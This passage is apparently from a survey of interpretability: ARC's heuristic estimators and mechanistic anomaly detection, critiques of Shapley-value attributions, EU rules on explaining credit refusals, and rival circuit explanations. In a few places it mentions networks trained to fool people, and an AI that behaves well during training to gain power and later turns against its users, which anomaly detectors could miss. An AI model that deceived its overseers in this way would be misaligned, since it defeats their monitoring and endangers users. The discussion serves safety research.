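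"Mechanistic" still has no formal definition, only the working rule against assuming that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. In 2026, ARC's Mike Winer explained how far this rule extends. Suppose an analyst calculates the distribution of activations in layer 4 from the weights, draws 100 samples from it, and finds that two later units are correlated. Under the rule, the analyst still can't assume that they are correlated in general. The same applies to any object that an analyst derives from the network, however complicated. Winer is this strict because training has optimised the network to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them.

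ARC also offers a simpler rule of thumb, that mechanistic algorithms avoid random sampling, but admits that it isn't entirely correct. Winer gives an example that breaks it. Take the whole numbers up to 2^30, about a billion, and give each one +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. (12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so it gets −1.) The task is to estimate the average. Suppose 1,000 random numbers produce 520 values of +1 and 480 of −1:

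- Sampling divides the sum by the number of values tried: 40/1,000 = 0.04.
- The mechanistic estimator assumes that +1 and −1 are equally common and that one number's value carries no information about another's. It therefore estimates 0 for every untried number, which gives 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004.

Both methods use the same random sample and differ only in what they infer about the other numbers. The mechanistic estimate is much better here. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, implies that the values cancel out about as well as random signs would. It was unproved when Winer wrote, but Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, has since proved it with Claude, the company's AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

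### The presumption of independence

An estimator needs some figure to start from. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose a default for two quantities X and Y when nobody knows how they are related:

E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y]

E stands for the average. Anyone who later finds a relation between X and Y should revise the estimate.

When its inputs are 0 or 1, the AND network's score is x1 · x2. If each input is 1 half the time, the default gives an average score of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is correct for independent inputs. But if x2 always equals x1, the true average is 0.5. Given an explanation that includes this relation, the estimator can correct its estimate without running the network.

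Mathematicians reason in the same way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives a probability of 1/(ln N)² for both, which implies there are infinitely many such pairs. But the two events are related, because if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and so more likely to be prime. Together, all the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

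The same reasoning fails when the two numbers are x and x + 1. It again predicts infinitely many pairs of primes, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues stress that the probabilities in such an argument don't account for the chance that someone will notice a relation that overturns it.

An estimator therefore always gives a number, which a new argument can always change, whereas a verifier gives no answer until a proof settles the question. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and an irrelevant argument shouldn't affect the result. They knew of no estimator with all six. They also don't expect every valid argument to improve an estimate. Correcting one error can make the total worse if that error was cancelling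 out another. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors.

### The no-coincidence principle

Starting from a default makes sense only if there is an explanation to find when the default is wrong. ARC expects one because of the no-coincidence principle, proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, there ought to be an explanation, even if nobody could prove it.

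The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible programs, which never give the same output for two different inputs. The program takes and returns 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the outputs were random, each would end in n zeros with probability 2^(−n), so about 2^n of them would be expected to do so. The probability that none do is roughly e^(−2^n). For n = 10, the expected number is 1,024, and the probability of none is about 1 in 10^445. Yet some programs produce no such outputs for an obvious reason. For instance, a program that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

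The conjecture is that some fast algorithm can check short explanations of this property. The algorithm must accept at least one explanation for every program that has the property, and none for 99% of random programs. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would imply that a large class of true statements all have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, which most computer scientists doubt. With 99%, the algorithm can sometimes accept an explanation for a program without the property, so an explanation only has to be strong evidence that the program has it.

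The principle doesn't require a reason for every chance event. Jacob Hilton of ARC gives the example of the roughly 1,000 possibilities that can be specified in 10 bits. If each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen. Those ten don't need an explanation, but a much larger number would be suspicious.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, finds the principle doubtful even within mathematics. One possible counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture. It states that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but Matolcsi reported in 2025 that ARC had found no simple argument for it. ARC therefore has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that it is true for a simple reason nobody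 has found.

ARC writes that it may stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and may change its research direction, if its conjecture about reversible programs is false.

### The matching sampling principle

Even if every network has an explanation, that doesn't determine how accurate an estimate based on it should be, or how long the calculation may take. In 2025, ARC chose sampling as the standard for both. A first version of its matching sampling principle has five parts:

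1. **Estimator.** For each network architecture, meaning the arrangement of units without particular weights, there is one estimator that works for all possible weights.
2. **Explanation.** For each setting of the weights, there is an explanation whose length is at most a constant multiple of the number of weights.
3. **Running time.** For any tolerance ε, the estimator takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
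4. **Error.** The squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output. This is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random outputs.
5. **Method.** The estimator is mechanistic.

For a classifier that accepts half of all inputs, a tolerance of 0.1 allows as much time as about 100 runs take, and an error of up to 0.05. Estimating the acceptance rate from 100 random inputs has the same standard error.

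This version has a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the average. ARC closes it by dividing the input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator now has to give the average over x for a context chosen at random. With a loan classifier, c might consist of 50 yes-or-no columns from the application form. These have more than 10^15 possible combinations, each with its own acceptance rate, and the explanation is far too short to list them all. The error condition becomes

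average over c of (estimate − true average over x)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance over x

The estimator has to be accurate only on average over contexts c, not for every context. ARC doesn't require accuracy for every context because c could itself be a program that the network runs. The explanation can't depend on c, so the stricter requirement would force the estimator to analyse even the worst possible program without an explanation specific to it.

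ARC limits the explanation's length because it wants to learn the explanation while the network is training, so each update must take little computation. ARC also argues that a network with much more structure than weights would be an outrageous coincidence. The Game of Life example in its 2022 essay shows that this argument has to be applied carefully. Cells on a grid live or die according to rules that fit into about 200 bits, but explaining a particular regularity could require a pattern of 250 cells. ARC suggests finding such patterns with a search that takes less computation than running the simulation. An estimator that ran this search within its allotted time wouldn't need the pattern in its explanation.

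ARC uses an imagined network with 100 yes-or-no inputs to show why a mechanistic estimator might be able to match sampling. A naive calculation gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a gap that sampling can detect with about 10,000 runs. One possible cause is that different parts of the network use the same inputs, which correlates their outputs. An explanation can describe this correlation, and the estimator can then use it to account for the gap without running the network.

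Another possibility is that only the first ten inputs matter, and the network returns 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations for no further reason. Even so, if the explanation includes the fact that the other 90 inputs are irrelevant, the estimator can get the exact answer with about a tenth of the work by running the network on all 1,024 combinations.

With time for only 512 runs, the estimator would try half the combinations and assume an average of 0.5 for the rest. If the outputs are effectively random, its typical error is about 0.011, compared with 0.022 for sampling. Because gains can be this modest, ARC aims only to match sampling in the general case. It hopes to do much better on trained networks, which should have more structure to exploit.

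An explanation is useless if nobody can find it, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version of the principle, which requires a second algorithm that follows the network's training and builds the explanation in a similar amount of time. If this took as long as the training, the total time would double, which ARC considers a small drawback if it helps avoid a catastrophe.

Most of the evidence so far comes from untrained networks. Wu and colleagues beat sampling on wide networks with random weights by using cumulant propagation, which doesn't need an explanation of the network. ARC also reports a method for estimating how often a layer of random ReLU units outputs only zeros. In 2025, ARC had a partial solution for networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer.

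These results don't test the central idea, which is to find structure in a trained network and give it to an estimator. In his 2026 account of ARC's work, Winer wrote that ARC didn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

ARC also hopes to use explanations to notice when a network accepts an input for a different reason than usual. Christiano introduced this idea, mechanistic anomaly detection, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). The essay imagines a diamond in a vault and a network that predicts what the security cameras will show. Normally the network predicts an image of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief is about to replace it with a fake, the network may predict the same image for another reason. The proposal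 has three steps:

1. Collect inputs on which the network gives the result for the right reason.
2. Find an explanation of why it gives that result on those inputs.
3. When a new input gives the same result, check whether the explanation still applies.

More generally, the method would work out how much of the difference between the new input's score and the average score, f(x*) − E[f], comes from the mechanisms that normally make the score vary.

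Suppose, for example, that x2 is 0 on every input in the collection, so OR has only ever accepted because x1 was 1. On a new input, (0, 1), the score is still 1 and the hidden units still have their usual values, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. The analyst has to trace h1 back to the inputs to discover that x2 produced it this time.

An ordinary outlier detector would also catch (0, 1), because it looks different from the earlier inputs. But it would raise false alarms about strange inputs that the network handles normally, and it could miss an ordinary-looking input that the network handles abnormally.

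Winer admitted in 2026 that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone found serious evidence for it. ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it works on explanations themselves.

Matolcsi suspects the problem is the phrase "for the usual reason". If a thief brings an unfamiliar drill and the security system responds in a new way, the diamond is still safe, but not for exactly the usual reason. Defining "the usual reason" narrowly would therefore cause constant false alarms, while defining it broadly could miss an AI system that behaves well during training to gain power and later turns against its users, because the same motive explains both behaviours.

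In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston et al. (2025) trained simpler detectors to find inputs that differed substantially from those in a training environment. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston et al. think the techniques may be good enough when little is at stake, but not yet when a mistake would be serious.

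### Facts that an explanation can take for granted

Matolcsi's main objection to ARC's plan is that he saw no principled way to decide which facts an explanation may assume when a network is trained on real data. It must assume some facts, which ARC calls empirical regularities. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the text it learned from does so, and nothing inside the network explains why. But if an explanation can also assume that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, the explanation is useless for safety.

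Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, replied that ARC now distinguishes facts about the data from facts about the computation, and that only facts about the data can go unexplained. ARC had once considered treating the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact. Christiano now thinks an estimator should be able to deduce how much losing the queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning against a given opponent, and do so more accurately than playing out many games would.

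Under this plan, researchers can still use samples to learn about the data, because nature, unlike the network, wasn't trained in a way that rewards looking good. They should also prefer simple facts about the data, such as "Obama follows Barack." The claim "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so no sensible learning method would adopt it as a fact about the data.

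Matolcsi also asked how an algorithm with limited time would decide what to explain. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An algorithm that looks for the best explanation might spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the parts of the network that matter for safety.

Christiano answers that ARC no longer plans to choose. A single explanation, roughly as large as the network, should be enough to answer typical questions about it, and the estimator can use its running time for details that have no structure. He concedes that ARC must still choose which facts to learn about the data. He proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the network's training error, because this should include everything that training could have taught the network.

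A related difficulty is that an AI system's success may depend on things outside it, such as a calculator, a website or other people. Christiano would learn facts about these too, for instance that the calculator gives correct answers. But he agrees that if the system builds another AI to do its work, there is no guarantee of how the new one will behave.

These replies partly answer the objection about empirical regularities by giving a reason to treat "Obama follows Barack" differently from "this model always behaves well". It is still disputed whether anyone can apply this distinction to a real network. Christiano acknowledges that separating the two kinds of fact will take real work, that ARC hasn't focused on it, and that the new plan looks much more ambitious than the old one. Matolcsi no longer followed the research closely enough to give a substantive response. The replies also don't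 settle how to define "the usual reason" in anomaly detection.

Christiano and Matolcsi disagree most about whether the explanations can be found at all. Christiano thinks explaining a network's behaviour is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network, and he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Matolcsi put the chance of the ambitious plan working at about zero.

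Both, however, consider it an important test to explain networks trained on purely computational tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list, where no facts about the outside world complicate the explanation. Matolcsi wrote that a single method that could explain several such networks on different tasks would be surprising and a reason for hope. Christiano expects that if ARC's approach fails, it will probably fail on networks like these.

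## Do additive scores show what would change the decision?

Most people whose loan application fails want to know what would have made it succeed. The features with the largest additive attributions are not always the ones to change, even when the attributions are exact, as the three small networks show. On (1, 1), with a zero baseline, both features have a Shapley value of 0.5 in AND, OR and SUM. But if x1 changes to 0, the score falls to 0 in AND and to 0.5 in SUM, so both networks reject, while OR still scores 1 and accepts.

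More samples wouldn't help, since the values are already exact. There is a proof that a large family of other formulas for dividing up the score can't help either, though a formula outside that family might.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider every attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions sum to the actual score minus the average score on the baseline. This is the efficiency axiom under another name.
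- Linearity: if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Occlusion isn't complete, because on AND it gives each feature a value of 1, and these sum to 2.

The theorem models reading an attribution as a statistical test. The reader starts with a claim about the classifier near one input, such as "small changes to x1 make no difference to the score", and uses the attributions to decide whether to reject it. The reader can use any decision rule. The rule's specificity is the probability of keeping the claim when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the claim when it is false. A perfect test scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the attributions and rejects the claim at random with probability p has a sensitivity of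 p and a specificity of 1 − p.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading it,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no rule can guarantee better results than the coin. Both figures are worst cases, for the classifiers on which the rule does worst. The theorem also assumes that the classifier could be any piecewise linear function, which includes functions that rise, level off and fall. Networks of ReLU units can represent these.

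Three networks, each with a single input x1, are enough to show why the theorem holds. Suppose x1 can take any value between 0 and 2, and we want to explain the score at x1 = 1 using a baseline of 0.

| Network | Score | At x1 = 0 | At x1 = 1 | At x1 = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAT | 2·ReLU(x1) − 2·ReLU(x1 − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RISING | ReLU(x1) | 0 | 1 | 1.1 |
| FALLING | 2·ReLU(x1) − 4·ReLU(x1 − 0.75) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

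By completeness, x1 has an attribution of 1 in all three networks, so a reader who sees only this number can't tell them apart. If the reader rejects "small changes make no difference" with probability p, they are right about RISING with probability p and about FLAT with probability 1 − p, the same as the coin. The number also doesn't show whether to raise or lower x1, because RISING and FALLING need opposite answers. Adding other features doesn't help. If all three networks add the same function of those features to their scores, the attributions still match by linearity.

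In the general proof too, someone can fix a network's behaviour near the input, then choose its behaviour further away to produce any attribution. This wouldn't work on a classifier that computes a weighted sum. Dividing a feature's attribution by its distance from the baseline then gives its weight, and from the weight the reader can work out how any change to that feature would affect the sum.

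Additive scores fail on AND, OR and SUM for a different reason. The effect of x1 depends on x2, and a single number per feature can't represent this. Changing x1 from 1 to 0 takes it all the way to the baseline, so there is no unexplored region in which the networks could differ.

### Results on trained networks

A worst-case theorem may not matter for ordinary trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether it does on real data. They repeatedly trained networks to high accuracy, computed Shapley values and Integrated Gradients for several features, and compared these values with how the networks behaved when the features changed. One task was to tell from the values whether the network's score rises or falls with a feature, which an applicant would need to know. The other was to tell whether the score depends on the feature at all near the input, as someone would ask about a watermark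 in a photograph.

The combinations of sensitivity and specificity were close to what random guessing would give, for example on the first task with wine-quality data and on the second with CIFAR-10 photographs. The researchers measured sensitivity and specificity because accuracy alone can be misleading. If the score rises with a feature in 80% of cases, someone who always answers "rises" is right 80% of the time without looking at any attributions.

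These results are more worrying than the theorem for anyone who uses attributions in practice, because nobody designed the networks to make attributions fail. But the results concern changes near one input. An attribution could be a poor guide to small changes and still identify features that matter over the whole distance from the baseline.

### Asking the classifier directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose making the change in question and running the classifier again. One run at x1 = 1.1 distinguishes FLAT, RISING and FALLING, and one run on (0, 1) shows whether removing x1 reverses the decision in AND, OR or SUM.

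If the question covers a range of changes, the analyst can try random values within it, provided there is a limit, L, on how fast the score can change. A score change of size ε then can't be confined to a very narrow part of the range, so each random value has at least some probability q of revealing it, and n values all miss it with probability at most (1 − q)^n. With q = 5%, 90 runs reduce the chance of missing it to about 1%. For a range of width proportional to δ, q is proportional to ε/(Lδ), so small effects in wide ranges take the most runs. The analyst also needs to know L, which is often hard to bound tightly for a large network.

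Direct querying is itself a form of sampling, so the theorem is an argument against summarising runs in one number per feature, not against sampling itself. Permutation sampling on AND already runs the network on (0, 1) and (1, 0). The outputs show what would change the decision, but averaging discards that information. Working from the weights doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem also applies to the exact values from Verified SHAP.

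The drawback of querying is that the analyst has to choose the question first. With 64 features, trying each one alone takes only 64 runs. But in a network like OR, no single change reverses the decision, and there are 2,016 pairs to try. An attribution is most useful here for choosing which queries to make.

### Why methods disagree

Different attribution methods can rank the same features in opposite orders, although each has calculated its own quantity correctly. Suppose a bank's classifier gives 0.7 to an applicant who has a steady salary or a guarantor, or both, and adds 0.3 for a clean repayment record. It accepts scores above 0.75. An applicant with all three scores 1, and with a zero baseline the methods give these values:

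| Method | Salary | Guarantor | Repayment record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| LIME, tenfold drop in weight per feature | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

The repayment record ranks last by Shapley value, yet it is the only feature whose loss alone would cause a rejection. Occlusion correctly identifies it as such. But occlusion also assigns zero to both the salary and the guarantor, and an applicant who gave up both on that basis would score 0.3 and be rejected too. The choice between Shapley values and occlusion therefore depends on which changes are being considered.

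Fokkema (2023) proves that no single attribution method, even one built for the purpose, can always show people what to change and also be robust, meaning that a small change in the input never causes a large change in the attribution. Suppose a bank approves loans below €10,000 and above €20,000, and applicants are willing to change the amount by up to €6,000. Someone asking for €13,900 has to ask for less and someone asking for €16,100 has to ask for more, so the attribution must be negative for the first and positive for the second. If it changes smoothly between them, it passes through zero somewhere, and an applicant at that point gets no guidance even though either direction would work. Fokkema finds counterexamples for LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and the result also covers explanations that name a single altered input. One way around this limit is to give the applicant several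 answers.

Attributions can also leave unclear what kind of change matters. *Signal or noise?* gives an example from networks that read electrocardiograms. A map that highlights the T-wave, one part of the heartbeat's trace, could mean that the wave's height, shape or timing mattered.

### Can an irrelevant feature have a large score?

The most heated dispute is about features that no sufficient set contains. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call these features irrelevant because they are never needed to guarantee the decision. No contrastive set contains them either, so they are never needed to change the decision.

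One of their examples is a classifier that accepts when x1 is 1 and at least one of x2 and x3 is 1. We can read it as a bank that lends only to adults (x1) with a salary (x2) or a guarantor (x3). It rejects the input (0, 0, 1), a minor with a guarantor. Being a minor guarantees rejection whatever the other features are, so {x1} is the only sufficient set, and x2 and x3 are irrelevant. But with a uniformly random background, the Shapley values are −0.417 for x1, −0.042 for x2 and +0.083 for x3.

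The value for x3 comes from coalitions in which the applicant's age is still unknown:

- With no features fixed, the classifier accepts 37.5% of inputs. Fixing x3 at 1 raises this to 50%.
- With x2 fixed at 0, it accepts 25%. Fixing x3 at 1 raises this to 50% too.
- With x1 fixed at 0, it accepts nobody, and x3 makes no difference.

Weighting these changes by the Shapley formula gives ⅓ × 0.125 + ⅙ × 0.25 = 0.083.

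Defenders of Shapley values can reply that +0.083 is the correct value for x3 but doesn't measure what would change the minor's rejection. Having a guarantor improves an applicant's chances on average, and the Shapley value measures that average over every combination of facts one might know about this applicant. The dummy axiom requires a value of zero only for a feature that never changes the score of any coalition, and x3 changes the scores of two. The ranking is also sensible here, because x1 has by far the largest value.

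That reply is less convincing for another of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples. The classifier accepts when x4 is 1 and exactly two of x1, x2 and x3 are 1. It rejects (1, 1, 1, 1). Changing any one of the first three features to 0 would reverse the decision, but changing x4 would not. x4 has a value of 0.17, and the others have −0.12 each. These averages are correct, but someone who uses the largest value to choose which feature to change first will choose x4.

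Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, measured how common such conflicts are by checking all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs on all 16 combinations of those inputs.

| Conflict | Functions with at least one case | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero value | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger value than a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
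| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest value | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The table compares values by size, ignoring sign. The first row is a problem only for people who expect irrelevant features to get zero. The second is more serious and affects one decision in ten. But most of these functions are arbitrary lists of zeros and ones that training is unlikely to produce, so the percentages don't show how often trained networks have the same conflicts.

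Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" as explanations. They suspect the flaw comes from using all coalitions, which makes sense for players in a game but perhaps not for features. Separately, in Huang and Marques-Silva's earlier experiments on classifiers simple enough for exact calculation, the SHAP software almost never ranked features in the same order as the exact Shapley values.

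Relevance isn't a complete guide to action either. A minor who learns that the guarantor is irrelevant might drop the guarantor, turn 18 and apply again. The bank would reject this application, (1, 0, 0), because the applicant has neither a salary nor a guarantor. The contrastive explanation {x1} is correct only if the other features stay the same, and the applicant needs to know that condition.

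### Repaired scores

Huang and Marques-Silva propose a score, based on a list of all the sufficient sets, that is zero for irrelevant features and non-zero for relevant ones. A related repair keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the average score with a value function v(S) that is 1 if the coalition S guarantees the decision and 0 if it doesn't. For the minor with a guarantor, x1 then gets 1, and x2 and x3 get 0. In the four-feature example, x1, x2 and x3 get ⅓ each and x4 gets 0.

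The repair resolves the complaint about irrelevant features, but it doesn't show what would change the decision. On (1, 1), every feature has a repaired value of 0.5 in both AND and OR, again because of symmetry and efficiency. The two networks have different sufficient sets, but reducing those sets to one number per feature loses the difference.

Huang and Marques-Silva's repaired score will also be hard to compute for complex models, as they acknowledge, because it requires every sufficient set and a single decision can have an enormous number of them.

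### Correlated features

Two features that carry the same information cause another problem. Suppose x1 and x2 are equal in all of a bank's data. Training could then produce a network whose score is x1 or one whose score is x2, and both would make the same decisions on every past applicant. An accurate attribution gives all the credit to x1 in the first network and to x2 in the second.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) turn this into a theorem about rankings in *The Attribution Impossibility*. They want a ranking to be faithful (it follows the attributions of the model being explained), stable (it is the same for every model the training procedure might produce) and complete (it orders every pair of features). If two possible models rank the same pair in opposite orders, no ranking can be all three. A complete ranking has to put one of the pair first, and a stable ranking has to put the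 same one first for both models, which contradicts the attributions of one of them.

The proof takes four lines, so it is more informative to ask how often training produces such models. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 small neural networks on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. For 380 of the 435 pairs of features, or 87%, the order was unstable, meaning it changed in more than 10% of comparisons between networks. To check that sampling error wasn't responsible, they explained one network 20 times with different background samples, and only 11% of pairs were unstable. Some of the instability between networks may come from the data used for each explanation, which varied between runs. In a test with decision-tree models, keeping those data the same reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102. *Signal or noise?* found a similar effect in its electrocardiogram networks, whose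 attribution maps had an average correlation of 0.52 when only the random seed for training differed.

Caraker and colleagues also simulated a lender that has to state its main reason for each refusal. They created 10,000 applications with five correlated kinds of income, including salary and bonus, and trained 25 tree-based models. Of the 6,602 applicants refused, 43% would have received a different main reason from at least one of the models. Correlation alone doesn't cause this disagreement. Real data on 32,581 loans had three groups of correlated features, but none of the rankings was unstable because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

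Their remedy is to train at least 25 models, average the attributions, and report a tie between features that the average can't separate. In the simulation, this gave every refused applicant a stable main reason. But the average describes a group of models, most of which had no part in the decision. If the model that refused an applicant relied on salary, an explanation that names salary is correct, even if another model would have relied on the bonus.

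A sufficient set would also change, from {x1} to {x2}, if the bank retrained its network and got the other version, so this isn't a weakness of additive scores in particular. Caraker and colleagues say that SHAP correctly computes the values for each model. The result matters most to people who use an explanation of one model to learn about the world or to judge a whole training procedure.

### Altered inputs that could never occur

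With correlated features, most methods also have to run the classifier on inputs unlike any in its data. If x1 and x2 are always equal, only the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) can distinguish the two networks, and no applicant will submit those. Training did nothing to make the networks' outputs sensible on such inputs, but the attributions depend on those outputs. Someone can even build a classifier to mislead methods that rely on altered inputs.

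The conditional value function avoids such inputs, but *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) shows that estimating it leads to other errors. In the paper's example, a model has the score 10·x2, which ignores x1. An analyst with 100 data points wants to explain the score of 10 at (5, 1), where x1 is far higher than at any other point. Only this point has x1 = 5, so the analyst estimates the average score at that value as 10, while the average over all the data is about 0. The Shapley formula then gives x1 a value of ½(10 − 0) + ½(10 − 10) = 5, half of the total, although x1 has no effect on the score and no connection with x2.

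More data would reduce this error, but exact matches are rare when there are many features or many possible values. Zhao and colleagues point out that a bank is unlikely to have even one other customer with exactly the same income and credit score. Analysts can fill the gaps by making an assumption about the data, such as that the features are independent, but a wrong assumption brings back the unrealistic inputs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

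The right choice depends partly on whether the explanation is meant to describe the classifier or the world. Suppose a bank records each applicant's total income, including one-off bonuses, and separately records the bonuses. If only regular income predicts repayment, a good classifier will subtract the bonus from the total. The bonus then gets a non-zero attribution, although its size is statistically unrelated to repayment. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressor variables and lists Shapley values, LIME and Integrated Gradients among the methods that give them importance. The attribution correctly describes the classifier, because changing the bonus alone would change the score. It would mislead only someone who concluded that people with large bonuses repay less often.

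### What a person refused credit is owed

European law now gives some guidance on which question an explanation has to answer. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused a person in Austria a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

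The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent different data about them would have changed the result. If the company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority must weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

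This requirement rules out handing over a network's weights, and probably a circuit with hundreds of parts. An average over 25 models is doubtful too, because the company applied only one of them. A list of additive scores could meet the requirement if the classifier computes a weighted sum, since the applicant could work out the effect of a change from the weights. If the classifier is a neural network, the applicant couldn't tell from such a list whether a higher income would have helped.

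The Court's suggestion is closest to a contrastive explanation or a direct query, such as "with an income of €2,400 instead of €2,000, we would have accepted you". The lender can check this statement by running the classifier once, without a proof or access to the weights. The altered application should be realistic, which may mean changing the applicant's tax payments along with the income.

Other statements an applicant might reasonably want are harder to support. "Your missed payments were enough for a refusal, whatever your income" covers every possible income, and "no smaller increase would have been enough" covers every smaller increase. A single counterexample would make either statement false, and a lender that has tried a thousand incomes without finding one hasn't proved either statement.

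## Can a structural explanation be shown to be right?

A single counterexample can refute a claim about what a classifier decides. A circuit explanation is harder to refute because it describes how the network reaches its decisions, and different circuits can produce the same decisions.

The small OR network makes the same decisions without h2, so a circuit that leaves h2 out would pass a test that compares only decisions. Comparing the scores would reveal the mistake, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which test will distinguish the right circuit from the other candidates.

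### Thousands of circuits that pass the same test

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted rival explanations for networks small enough to search thoroughly. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output to compute XOR. Then they removed parts of it in every possible way and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly.

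Each circuit also needs an interpretation. Méloux and colleagues read each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by dividing its activations into a low group and a high group. A unit like h1, which takes the values 0, 1 and 2, can be read as "at least one input is 1" or "both inputs are 1", depending on where the reader divides the values. Counting only interpretations that were consistent throughout a circuit, they found an average of 536 per circuit and more than 45,000 in total.

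Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR, for instance, can be computed as "one or the other, but not both" or as "x1 without x2, or x2 without x1". Méloux and colleagues looked for two candidate algorithms and found both, with 159 different ways of matching their variables to groups of units.

When the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

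Spare capacity probably explains much of this, since two hidden units are enough for XOR. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, although it stopped falling after four gates. But they also trained a larger network on real data, to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. Choosing the smallest circuit wouldn't settle which explanation is right. Méloux and colleagues report that size didn't single one out, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

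### When any mapping is allowed

A search for an algorithm inside a network needs a standard for success. The usual one is causal abstraction, which Geiger (2025) presents as a common language for patching, circuit analysis and several other methods. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the activations that represent this variable. The usual test takes two inputs, a base and a source:

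1. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give one variable the value it has on the source input.
2. Run the network on the base input, but patch in the matching activations from the source input.
3. Check whether the two outputs agree.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base-source pairs on which the algorithm and the network agree. For AND, suppose the algorithm's variable is "both inputs are 1" and h2 represents it. With (1, 1) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, the variable becomes false and h2 becomes 0, so both the algorithm and the network reject.

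The test requires a mapping from activations to variables. Early work assumed that each variable had its own units. A later method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a rotation of the activations, so a variable can correspond to a direction across many units.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task, in the sense that the test measures. The proof has four further assumptions:

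- The possible inputs are countable, as digital images and texts are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit into the order of the network's layers.

If no layer loses information, different inputs produce different activations. A complicated enough mapping can therefore recover the input from the activations, calculate whatever variable the algorithm needs, and after the swap choose activations that lead to the required output. The mapping then carries out the algorithm, while the network itself could be doing something else.

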